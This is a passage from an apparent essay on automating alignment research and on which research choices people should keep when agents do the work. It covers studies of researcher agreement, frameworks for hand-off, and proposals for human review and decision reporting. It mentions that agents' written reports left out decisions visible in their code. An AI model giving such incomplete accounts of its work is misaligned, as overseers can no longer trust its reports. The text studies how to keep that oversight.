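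Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the pair who had not joined that discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Preferences compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
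| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences a researcher still held strongly afterwards, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s in percentage terms. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement rose to 83%, but that left fewer than 20 comparisons.

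The recorded discussions help explain the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers made different factual predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle some of these. In another 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, which more data wouldn't resolve.

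The choice between two proposals would often change even if another experienced researcher replaced the manager, but this doesn't establish that little would be lost if agents chose the direction. All the proposals came from one AI system, which had already filtered them for quality, and the researchers might agree much more about which ideas are bad. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the level of agreement doesn't show whose choices were right.

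Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals with strongly held preferences, and estimated that human experts would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the others were close to chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs whose proposals shared one, although there were only 18 such pairs. Choosing what to study often means noticing that someone has asked the wrong question, so this is a worrying fault in a system that works from instructions.

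### Where people should stay

Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both propose that people design the evaluations that agents optimise for in automated research. By the argument above, people should keep this task because benchmarks determine what counts as an answer. This arrangement may not last, because Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would automatically generate an evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered fault. Whoever picked the examples would still have some influence, but the tool would decide what the examples have in common.

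Africa (2026) divided research into four categories in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He expected AI to take over nearly all specified technical work, such as running a benchmark on a new model, within six to twelve months. He expected open-ended work within a field to follow less predictably. He thought people would remain essential for at least 18 months in turning a vague concern into a precise question and in judging which directions matter. In his view, an AI system can suggest 20 ways to define a problem but can't yet replace the person who decides which one captures the concern.

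Africa supports the distinction with a lot of evidence about execution, but concedes there is little quantitative evidence about the skill of making questions precise. His categories also divide the sycophancy study awkwardly. He classes designing a new evaluation for sycophancy as open-ended technical work, but assigns to human judgement the job of defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to write an evaluation for it. Whoever writes a sycophancy evaluation also has to decide what sycophancy is, so the manager could hand over the definition along with the design.

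Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to raise a number. Other work resembles ordinary empirical science, where people can test an interpretation's predictions. People can evaluate conceptual work only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record of doing so is much weaker. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research and wants to use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. He also describes letting AI research run without waiting for people, who evaluate it as it appears and intervene only if they find a problem. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the quality or safety of the research.

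If reviewers don't see the choices that matter, they can gradually hand those choices over to the AI without anyone deciding to. For example, another team can repeat a sycophancy experiment to check its empirical results, but repeating it with the same judge won't test the conceptual decision to count polite evasion as honesty.

Bowkis and colleagues make the argument closest to the one set out here. They expect that early in automation, people will set targets and directions, and agents will do tasks that look well defined but contain many judgement calls. For example, an agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret what happens and how to present it. Later, as agents propose metrics and directions themselves, people would resemble a funding body that judges the results of a grant. Bowkis and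 colleagues also count steering a body of research among the tasks where people's judgement is unreliable, and Baig and colleagues' results support this.

### Three ways to draw the line

A company could divide the work by type of choice. People would settle the metric, the benchmarks, the baseline and the stopping rule, and agents would settle everything else. This division is easy to apply, even before any results exist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic is considering mandatory human review of "certain decisions" but has not said which ones. However, a choice's label is a poor guide to its effect. "Discard incoherent replies" sounds like data cleaning, so a rule that kept only "scientific" choices for people would probably leave it to the agent, even though it could change the results.

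Alternatively, people could make only the choices that affect the conclusion. The agent would change each open choice in turn, rerun the analysis, and send the manager those that alter the result. With ten choices that have two options each, this takes ten extra runs, compared with 1,024 runs to test every combination. Changing one choice at a time can miss cases where two choices matter only together. It can also miss choices like dropping the failed model, which didn't change the answer but did change the next question. Once the manager sees that the lenient judge favours M, he knows which judge gives the result he wants, so he should pick one before he learns which way each judge moves the result.

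The company could instead require every agent to report its decisions, with the options it considered and the reason for each choice. Bowkis and colleagues mention interfaces that make agents flag important decisions, though they doubt that better interfaces will be enough. Reporting takes little effort and leaves the agent free to work, but an agent can't report a choice it doesn't recognise as one. Balaji and colleagues found decisions in agents' code that the written reports left out.

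The manager can measure that gap by writing an instruction with ten ambiguities he already knows about and counting how many the agent reports. He also needs to test the people who review the agent's list. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and recording the share that human reviewers override. If the agent reports nine of the ten ambiguities but the reviewers catch only two of ten bad choices planted in the list, having the agent report more ambiguities won't help.

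These rules can be combined. The agent lists the choices it made, software reruns the study with the alternatives to find which choices change the answer, and the manager decides those, along with a few reserved in advance. Even then, what the agent reports as finished will influence which study is chosen next. The manager could also ask the agent to list in each report the questions it considered closed and its evidence for closing them.
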